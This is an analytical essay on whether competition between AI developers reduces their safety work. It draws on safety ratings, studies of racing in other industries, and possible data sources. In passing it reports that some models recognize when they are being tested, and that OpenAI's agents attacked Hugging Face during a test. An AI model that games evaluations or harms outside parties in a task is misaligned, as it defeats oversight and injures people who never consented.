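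The index's closest measure of spending is funding for outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind's own fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. These amounts are so small for companies of this size that doubling them would not noticeably change a company's total safety investment.

Early ratings could also rise without any increase in safety investment. When the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' safety policies, Google DeepMind got 75% and lost points mainly because it was still preparing its policy on scaling up models. Publishing that policy could have raised its score without any change in the number of people working on safety.

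Dropping the information-sharing grade and averaging the other five leaves the four companies in the same order, but those five grades also rely mostly on public documents. The index is also meant to influence what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a way to counter competitive pressure by making safety practices visible and creating "reputational pressure". A company that cares about its reputation with customers or investors may therefore improve its documents first, since that costs less than improving its safety work.

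Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try to trick them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst, and the companies' ranking depended on the test. But these tests don't measure spending either, and they don't cover precautions such as securing the model against theft.

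A larger budget could also make leaders look more careful than they are. Suppose one company has $10 billion to spend and another has $1 billion, and both put 5% into safety, which comes to $500 million and $50 million. The richer company can publish more research, pay more outside testers and write longer reports, so it gets a better rating. It can also afford to train better models. If it then cut its safety share to 2%, it would still spend four times as much on safety as its rival. Ratings and capability would still rise together, even though the leader gave safety a lower priority than its rival did.

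Budgets can't explain the whole ranking. Google and Meta are much richer than Anthropic but score lower, so how a company chooses to spend its money, or at least what it publishes about that spending, must also matter.

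## Studies of competition and safety in other industries

The effect of competition is hard to isolate with only four to nine AI companies to compare. Economists studying older industries have had data on thousands of projects or millions of transactions, and sometimes on a group of people who did the same work under less competitive pressure. Their results suggest that competition can make people less careful, but can also improve quality under some conditions.

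### Scientists racing to publish

The strongest evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective quality scores for every structure. Scientists get more credit for publishing first, so a team that suspects it has rivals has to choose between improving its result and publishing before them.

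Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, because they couldn't observe how worried each team was about rivals. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. Those with high predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

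The main objection is that important proteins may be harder to work on. Controlling for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, and the gap also appeared among projects run by the same lead scientist. Hill and Stein also used structural-genomics teams as a comparison group. These publicly funded scientists are tasked with covering as many kinds of protein as possible, and they have less reason to race because they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures.

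The structural-genomics teams spent more time on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while other scientists spent less. Hill and Stein subtracted the difference in the structural-genomics teams from the difference among other scientists, and estimated that competition made scientists finish promising structures over four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. The structural-genomics teams' work on promising proteins was also somewhat lower in quality. Either these proteins were harder in ways the data didn't capture, or these teams also cared a little about being first.

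Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists from several fields and randomly varied how much competition they expected. Those who expected more competition worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Random assignment rules out the objection about difficult proteins, but people may not behave in a laboratory the way they answer a survey.

This is good evidence that the threat of a rival makes people less careful, but it doesn't show that leaders are more careful than followers. In Hill and Stein's model, teams work in secret and nobody knows who is ahead. Their result therefore supports the idea that competition affects everyone in a field more than the idea that being ahead makes a developer more careful. The similar testing times at OpenAI and Anthropic also suggested a field-wide effect.

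### Garages that pass polluting cars

In New York State, private garages, dealers and gas stations test cars for excessive emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 locations from 2007 to 2010. It found that drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

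Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the type, age and mileage of the car. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this increase amounts to slightly more than 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor probably had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

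Garages choose where to open, so places with many garages may differ from places with few in other ways that affect the results. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition was the cause. However, they found no such increase at locations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose.

The study also compared cars tested under different rules. A car from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of its computer's self-checks incomplete, while a newer car could have only one. The looser rule made it easier to cheat on older cars by erasing their fault records shortly before the test. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. The stricter rule seems to have removed most of the effect of competition by making the test harder to manipulate.

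Bennett and colleagues' estimates support a narrower conclusion than their claim that entrants lead the "race to the bottom". With no competitor nearby, new garages had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established ones. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at new garages and 0.07 points at established ones. On these figures, new garages are more lenient than established ones only when they have at least five competitors nearby, and the average garage had 1.6.

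The entrant version of the claim is about how incumbents respond to a new competitor, not how the entrant behaves. Established garages were more lenient where they had more competitors, which is consistent with this version. But the study compares different places and doesn't follow the same garage before and after a new one opens, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of a new entrant than about the effect of competition in general.

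### Airlines with low profits

A company that is falling behind may cut back on safety because it is short of money. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality* with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin the year before, so the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. Less profitable airlines had higher accident rates, particularly the small and midsize ones in the sample.

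The main objection is that bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. Using the previous year's profits doesn't rule this out, because a badly run airline may stay badly run for years. Low profits also have causes other than competition, such as expensive fuel or a recession.

Airline deregulation is a more direct test of competition. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which let new airlines enter and compete on price. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found no decline in safety across the industry afterwards, and weak evidence that accident rates had improved relative to the earlier trend. Better aircraft could have hidden some harm from competition, but the finding is still evidence against the view that more rivals always mean less safety.

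A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found instead that airlines were safest when their profits were much higher or much lower than they had recently been, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on safety to reach it. If AI companies behave the same way, the least careful developer would be one almost level with its rivals, and a developer far behind might be as careful as one far ahead.

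### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

None of these studies measures how far ahead or behind a competitor is. The closest parallel to the own-lead version in other industries comes from research on investment funds, because investors compare funds by their annual results and anyone can see the ranking in June. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds that were losing at mid-year tended to increase the volatility of their investments more than funds that were winning.

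Later studies disagreed about whether losing fund managers really took more risk. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traced the disagreement to a statistical problem. Ranking funds by their performance in the first half of the year also sorts them by how much risk they took in that half. Unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal, so funds can seem to respond to their rank when they aren't. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that losing managers took more risk.

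The effect may be small, though. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* reports that hedge funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking had second-half volatility only 0.2% higher on average than those at the top. The best performers also increased their risk, so being ahead didn't reliably make managers cautious. Volatility is an imperfect stand-in for safety, for the same reason as in the tournament experiments.

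### When competition improves quality

Bennett and colleagues describe several cases where competition raised quality. Car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors keep more goods in stock. They cite a study of General Motors dealers in which each additional competitor, up to the eighth, improved service a little. But other research found that competition reduced inventories at factories and some retailers.

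A customer notices an empty shelf immediately and can go to another store. The New York garages responded to the same kind of pressure, because a driver who fails a test can go to another garage. Competition gave customers more of what they wanted in both industries, but drivers wanted to pass the test, and other people breathed the exhaust. Whether competition improves safety seems to depend on whether buyers can judge safety, who suffers when it is poor, and how much more the first company to finish earns.

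| Case | Can buyers judge quality? | Who bears most of the harm? | Does finishing first pay more? | Result with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods in stock | Yes | Customers | No | Usually better stocked |
| Airline safety | Hardly | Passengers, crew and the airline | No | No decline after deregulation |
| Emissions tests | They can see whether the car passed | The public | No | More lenient tests |
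| Protein structures | Yes, if they are experts | Other scientists | Yes | Lower quality |

The protein case shows that visible quality isn't always enough to prevent rushing, since scientists still rushed when anyone could look up a structure's scores. The prize for winning was also fairly modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race got 21% fewer citations than the winners.

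Airline passengers can't judge safety well. Savage argues in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that this is why airlines rarely advertise it. An airline gains little from being safer than average if passengers don't notice. But an airline that crashes a plane loses the plane and pays higher insurance premiums, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets minimum safety standards for all airlines. Although customers couldn't prevent a race to the bottom on safety, these pressures may have done so.

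### Can customers judge the safety of AI?

Customers can judge how reliable a model is, but not how thoroughly its developer tested it for rare disasters. Competition is therefore more likely to improve reliability than to improve that kind of testing. Safety ratings don't solve this, because they rely heavily on what companies choose to publish.

AI developers, like drivers in New York, often choose who tests their product. An outside evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, though METR has still published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models. The results for newer cars suggest that this pressure matters less when a test is hard to manipulate, but AI evaluations are becoming easier to manipulate because some models recognize when they are being tested.

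### Who would suffer the harm?

Competition is least likely to help with harms that fall mostly on people who never bought the product. Bad advice mostly hurts the person who asked for it, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly hurt others. Hugging Face, for example, wasn't taking part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more emissions cheating where carmakers faced fiercer competition. The extra pollution also mostly affected people other than the customers.

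Savage models an airline's expected safety cost per flight as e(S) + (1 − S)D, where S is the probability of avoiding a crash, e(S) is the cost of precautions, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. An airline has no reason to choose less safety than the level that minimizes this sum, because it would pay more to offer a worse product.

D includes only the damage the company itself would pay for. Suppose that halving the risk of a disaster always doubles the cost of precautions. Then a company that would pay for only 1% of the damage would minimize its costs by accepting ten times the risk it would accept if it had to pay for all of it. The real relationship between the cost of precautions and risk is unknown for AI, but a catastrophe could easily do more damage than any company could pay for.

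### Does the first developer take most of the reward?

Ordinary product releases suggest that an AI company that launches a month late usually loses some revenue but not the whole market. Leading models have held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell to businesses at the same time. By this measure, AI is less winner-take-all than many people who work in it believe.

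Hill and Stein's results suggest that a moderate reward for being first can make people rush. Developers may also expect future leads to be worth much more, because if AI speeds up AI research, a company slightly ahead could use its better models to get further ahead. Managers act on the reward they expect, so they may cut safety tests to win a permanent advantage that turns out not to exist.

### How far the comparison carries

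AI developers meet enough of these conditions that competition could plausibly affect safety, mainly for harms that customers can't see and wouldn't suffer. The size of the effect in other industries can't be applied to AI. For example, a 0.09-point change in the pass rate for emissions tests can't be converted into weeks of testing for a frontier model.

There are so few AI companies that OpenAI or Anthropic can reasonably expect its rivals to notice what it does and perhaps copy it, which could lead to restraint as well as racing. A garage, by contrast, has no reason to think its own leniency will change how the whole state tests cars. If the first few competitors have the largest effect, as they did in New York, one more AI developer might change little.

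AI also changes faster than the fields these studies cover. An accident meant much the same thing throughout the 30 years of Rose's data, and Hill and Stein could compare proteins using the same quality scores. Two AI models released a year apart may need completely different tests, so a researcher can't assume that a shorter test is a worse one.

The hardest problem is that the worst harms from AI may never have happened before. Large American airlines had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s, and fatal accidents were so rare that Rose had to combine them with other accidents to get useful estimates. An AI company could run ten times a careful company's risk of catastrophe for several years without one occurring, and its record would look the same. A catastrophe caused by an AI model also might leave no chance to correct the mistake, whereas Hill and Stein found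 that follow-up work recovered most of the quality lost when scientists rushed protein structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

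## Separating competition from other causes at AI companies

To know whether competition changed a company's safety work, we would have to know what the company would have done at the same time in a different competitive position. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro had been a disappointment in March 2025 and OpenAI had kept its lead. If OpenAI would then have given o3's testers three more weeks, losing the lead shortened testing by three weeks. It had no effect on testing time if OpenAI would have launched o3 on the same day anyway.

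Researchers can't observe how much a company would have invested in safety under different competitive pressure, so they have to estimate it from the company's own past or from another company. Both are poor substitutes because they differ in more than competition. OpenAI had weaker models and fewer customers in 2023 than in 2025, and Anthropic has different founders from OpenAI.

A company's own statements don't separate competition from other causes either. thezvi read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. But the same prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed training a new model by more than a month, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

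### Growth, smaller steps and automation

If commercial growth takes resources from safety work, safety's share of those resources should fall when demand jumps, whatever the company's competitive position. OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the promised chips while GPT-4 was far ahead of rival models, which fits this explanation well.

Anthropic's recent finances fit less well with the idea that serving customers leaves too little computing power for research. Tom's Hardware reports that the company told investors its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. But serving customers took no more than 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026, compared with up to 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown 14-fold. Serving customers therefore probably wasn't crowding out research as a whole. It could still have crowded out safety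 research, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them.

Growth is also hard to separate from competition, because customers who have to wait can go to a rival. The best test would be a period when demand jumped and no rival had a comparable model, and the months after GPT-4's launch are the only good example.

Tests may also have gotten shorter because each model was a smaller step beyond the last. If so, minor updates should get short tests and new generations long ones at every company. Checking this requires a measure of how big each step was. OpenAI has published a candidate called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then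 a huge leap to GPT-6.2.

By that standard, OpenAI's short tests in 2024 and 2025 look defensible, and its tests should have become longer in 2026. But the figures cover only pretraining. Most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training, so the figures would leave out the jump in ability that made o3's short tests worrying.

Faster development could also shorten tests when models improve in large steps. Anthropic warned investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

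Automated testing should take fewer days without reducing the amount of testing. A company that had only become more efficient would check as many dangers as before and keep the slow tests that need human experts. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why OpenAI left out expensive fine-tuning tests for its newer models. A company can also use the time that automation saves either to test more or to launch sooner. If competition pushes it to launch sooner, automation and competition are both partly responsible for the shorter test.

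### Leaders, values and revised promises

A leadership conflict should produce a sudden change at one company, mostly in the teams whose leaders lost the conflict. The change should last even if the company later regains its lead, and it shouldn't appear at other companies. The end of the Superalignment team resembles this pattern, but METR's testing times in February 2025 don't, because they were similarly short at OpenAI and Anthropic.

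Founders' values should produce differences between companies that persist as their competitive positions change. Anthropic has consistently ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's ratings, which fits this prediction. Its unusual structure fits too. Vox reported in 2023 that the founders were giving up control of the board to a group of experts who would gain only a limited amount if the company succeeded.

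But stable values can't easily explain changes in behavior. The same founders promised in 2023 to pause, dropped that promise in February 2026 and delayed training in November. Anthropic's stock market listing will be a better test, because the company will face new pressure from public investors while its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes. If safety's share of resources then falls, the founders' values weren't enough to protect it.

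Companies may also revise their safety commitments because they have learned something. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds problems. He expected companies to revise them as the technology and their understanding of it changed. If learning is the main reason, revisions should follow new evidence about models and tests, and should tighten some rules while loosening others. Karnofsky later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but he made this argument 14 months earlier.

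### Incidents and politics

If security incidents drive safety investment, a company should tighten its safeguards within weeks of an incident, and the company responsible for it should usually do the most. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 fits this pattern well. Sam Altman called the attack on Hugging Face "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after its own incidents.

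Any effect of a competitive lead on safety investment should last as long as the lead does, while the effect of an incident should fade if nothing else goes wrong. OpenAI's behavior during a year without incidents would therefore tell us more about the effect of competition than its behavior in the weeks after an attack.

Political pressure should affect all the companies under one government at about the same time, and it should make a company behave differently in different countries. Meta's plan to handle reviews for European users separately is the clearest example. Governments can also be inconsistent. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information about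 the safety and security of its products, among other subjects.

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told investors regulatory scrutiny could force it to change how it develops, tests or releases models. The company therefore had some reason to worry about regulators when Amodei announced the training delay in November, even though the White House opposed a slowdown.

### When safety work changes a company's position

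Safety work can also affect competitive position, a problem called reverse causation. If two equally capable companies finish training a model on the same day, and one tests for two weeks and the other for twelve, the first will lead for ten weeks. A comparison during that time would show that the leader did less testing. If being ahead does make companies more careful, this could hide that effect.

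Holding a model back has a similar effect on rankings of public models. Anthropic looked like a follower while it kept the first Claude private in 2022, and again while it held back Mythos in 2026. Its prospectus lists the business risk that stronger safeguards can delay new models and weaken the company's competitive position.

Safety work could also help a company get ahead. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success followed from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, careful companies gain customers, and market leaders will tend to be careful even if being ahead has no effect on a company's behavior.

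These two kinds of reverse causation bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger. A study could therefore miss a real effect of position on safety, or find a strong correlation between them when there is no effect.

The order of events helps a little in separating competition from other causes. A company does most of its testing before a new model can take the lead, so the lead can't have caused those tests. To measure the lead's effect, researchers should look at the company's next model. For example, o3's tests show how OpenAI behaved before it regained the lead, and only tests of its later models could show whether the lead made it more careful. But most leads are so short that the company's position may have changed again before the next model is ready to test.

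### How the explanations fit the main episodes

In the table below, the "Position" column covers the claim that competitive position affects safety investment, and the other columns cover rival explanations. "Yes" means an explanation predicts what happened, which doesn't prove it was the cause.

| Episode | Position | Growth | Smaller steps | Automation | Leadership conflict | Founders' or leaders' values | Incidents | Politics and regulation |
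|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's six months of tests, 2022–23 | Yes | – | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Google's faster reviews, 2022–23 | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Superalignment's missing chips, 2023–24 | – | Yes | – | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Meta's Responsible AI team split up, 2023 | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| GPT-4o's one week of catastrophic-risk tests, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – | – | – | – |
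| o3's short tests, 2025 | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Meta's automated reviews, 2025 | Partly | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, February 2026 | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Meta's expanded work on catastrophic risks, 2026 | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | – | – |
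| OpenAI's training pauses, August–September 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's training delay, from November 2026 | Partly | – | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Competitive position fits four of the 12 episodes well, but at least one other explanation also fits each of those four to some extent. Google's faster reviews are the best evidence for the claim, because the only other explanation in the table that fits them is the demand for chatbots that ChatGPT had revealed. Meta's split is weaker evidence than it looks, because cost cutting might also explain it and the table has no column for that.

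Column totals don't measure how important each cause was. A leadership conflict can only explain events at a company that had one, so it will fit few rows, however important it was at OpenAI.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences to deal with rival explanations. They measure how much an affected company changed and subtract how much unaffected companies changed over the same period.

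Suppose a rival's release alarms one company, which cuts its testing time from 20 days to 12, while testing at other companies falls from 20 days to 17. The estimated effect of the release is (12 − 20) − (17 − 20), or −5 days. The subtraction removes the three days that every company lost, perhaps because of automation. Comparing changes instead of levels also removes lasting differences between companies, such as their founders' values. Hill and Stein similarly used structural-genomics teams as a comparison group.

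The method assumes that without the release, the affected company would have changed as much as the others did. This is doubtful for companies as different as Meta and Anthropic. The method also requires that the release not affect the other companies, which is an even bigger problem because a strong new model threatens every AI developer.

In the example, the other companies may have cut three days of testing because the release alarmed them too. If so, competition led the first company to cut eight days, not five. If the release had alarmed all the companies equally, the estimate would be zero, no matter how much testing they cut.

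A company that gains from the release is also a bad comparison, because the release may shift its safety standards in the opposite direction. If ChatGPT's success made OpenAI more careful, subtracting OpenAI's change from Google's would exaggerate how much Google had loosened its standards.

Even a perfect comparison group would be too small for a permutation test, which researchers can use to check whether a result might be due to chance. They treat each company in turn as the affected one and recalculate the estimate. The p-value is the share of these estimates that are at least as extreme as the real one. With one affected company among four, the p-value can't be lower than 25%, because the real estimate is always one of the four. Reaching the usual 5% threshold would take at least 20 companies.

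Studying several releases together would help. Suppose that after each of three releases, such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3, the most threatened of the four companies also cut its safety work the most. If each company were equally likely to make the biggest cut each time, the probability of this would be 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. But OpenAI was the most obviously threatened company after two of these releases, so a habit of OpenAI's could produce the same pattern. Researchers would also need a single measure of safety work covering all four companies on all three dates, and no such measure exists.

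### Closures make better news than growth

The public record is also more likely to include cuts to safety teams than expansions. When a company closes a safety team, journalists have an event with a date and often a former employee who is willing to talk. A team that grows from 20 people to 35 over a year gives them much less to write about. If ten safety teams shrank and ten grew, but journalists reported eight of the cuts and two of the expansions, cuts would seem four times as common as expansions.

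Anthropic says that hundreds of its people work to protect against AI's downsides. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and outsiders can't track how the number has changed. By contrast, the month when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team is public.

This bias makes safety work seem to have declined more than it has. It wouldn't by itself create a false link between safety and competitive position, but it could if journalists looked harder for cuts at companies that were falling behind, or were quicker to blame the race when they found one. That seems plausible, because a cut makes a better story at a company that has just lost its lead than at one that is comfortably ahead.

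Companies create a bias in the other direction by publicizing their sacrifices. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses in 2026, but a company that considers a pause and decides against it has no reason to tell anyone. Researchers could avoid both biases by first listing every safety team and then counting each team's members at fixed intervals, whether or not the team had been in the news.

### The International AI Safety Report on competition

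The second *International AI Safety Report* supports the reasoning behind the claim. Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. Countries may face a similar choice if they think other countries aren't taking comparable precautions.

These conclusions are about incentives and don't show how much safety work any company has given up. Bengio and colleagues also note that developers may have too little incentive to prevent harms to outsiders. A company with no competitors would have the same problem, so low safety spending alone isn't evidence that competition is the cause.

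Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and what gets in the way when they don't. Outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, partly because many of the frameworks are new and companies publish little about them. An earlier study they cite found that companies had kept some kinds of voluntary commitment better than others.

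### Data that would help

Company filings are a promising source now that Anthropic has to report to public investors. In its prospectus, the company estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It keeps earning money from these customers until it finishes investigating and restricts or blocks them.

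Anthropic took in about $33 billion in those nine months, according to figures from The Indian Express and thezvi, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If their share of revenue rose whenever a rival became more competitive, Anthropic might have been enforcing its rules less strictly under competitive pressure. But not all of the violations would be dangerous, and the share could also rise because more people were trying to misuse Claude.

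OpenAI's finances will stay private for longer. The company filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares, but Altman has since signaled that it won't go ahead while safety risks are growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic also plans to publish its internal measurements regularly, Soni reports. A series of figures for safety's share of research computing would be much more useful than the single 6% from July, but researchers would have to interpret it carefully. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less computing power than training large frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety's share would therefore fall when a big training run began and rise when the company postponed one, even if safety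 researchers kept the same number of chips.

Automation could also change safety's share of research computing. If Anthropic's disputed 12% figure is safety's share of AI-run research, as Infobae also understood it, and AI-run research used a quarter of all research computing, then an overall safety share of 6% would mean that safety received 4% of the rest. If AI-run research grew to half of the total and those two separate shares stayed the same, safety's overall share would rise to 8% without anyone giving safety a higher priority.

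A company's competitive position would be easier to measure if other companies published perplexity figures, as OpenAI has. OpenAI's figures include a model it hasn't released, so they are closer to what its managers knew about the company's progress. But the figures are hard to compare between companies because models differ in their training data and in how they divide up text.

Governments will also soon have more information. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act covers evaluations, risk assessment, security and serious incidents for the most advanced models. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, neither set of rules covers safety budgets or staff numbers. But if regulators collect dated reports on every advanced model, they could compile a full record of tests, including those for launches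 that drew no complaints. Anthropic wants governments to require companies to publish risk evaluations and summaries of their safety tests, which would let outsiders compile much of this record.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) already includes a company survey with six questions about outside testing before release and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. If companies answered with numbers, and the institute asked the same questions every year, researchers could follow each company through several changes in competitive position. OpenAI's new series of public reports on unexpected AI behavior would help them separate the effects of incidents from those of competition.

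Outside evaluators who work inside the companies are in the best position to answer the question. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so they can verify safety practices and monitor measurements like these. But they may not be able to publish what they learn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

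Evaluators could publish a less sensitive record that includes each model's testing plan, recorded as soon as the company makes it, and every later change, with its date and the reason managers gave. If, two days after a rival's launch, a company cut its planned testing from 20 days to 10, the original plan would be the closest available record of what the company would have done without the rival.
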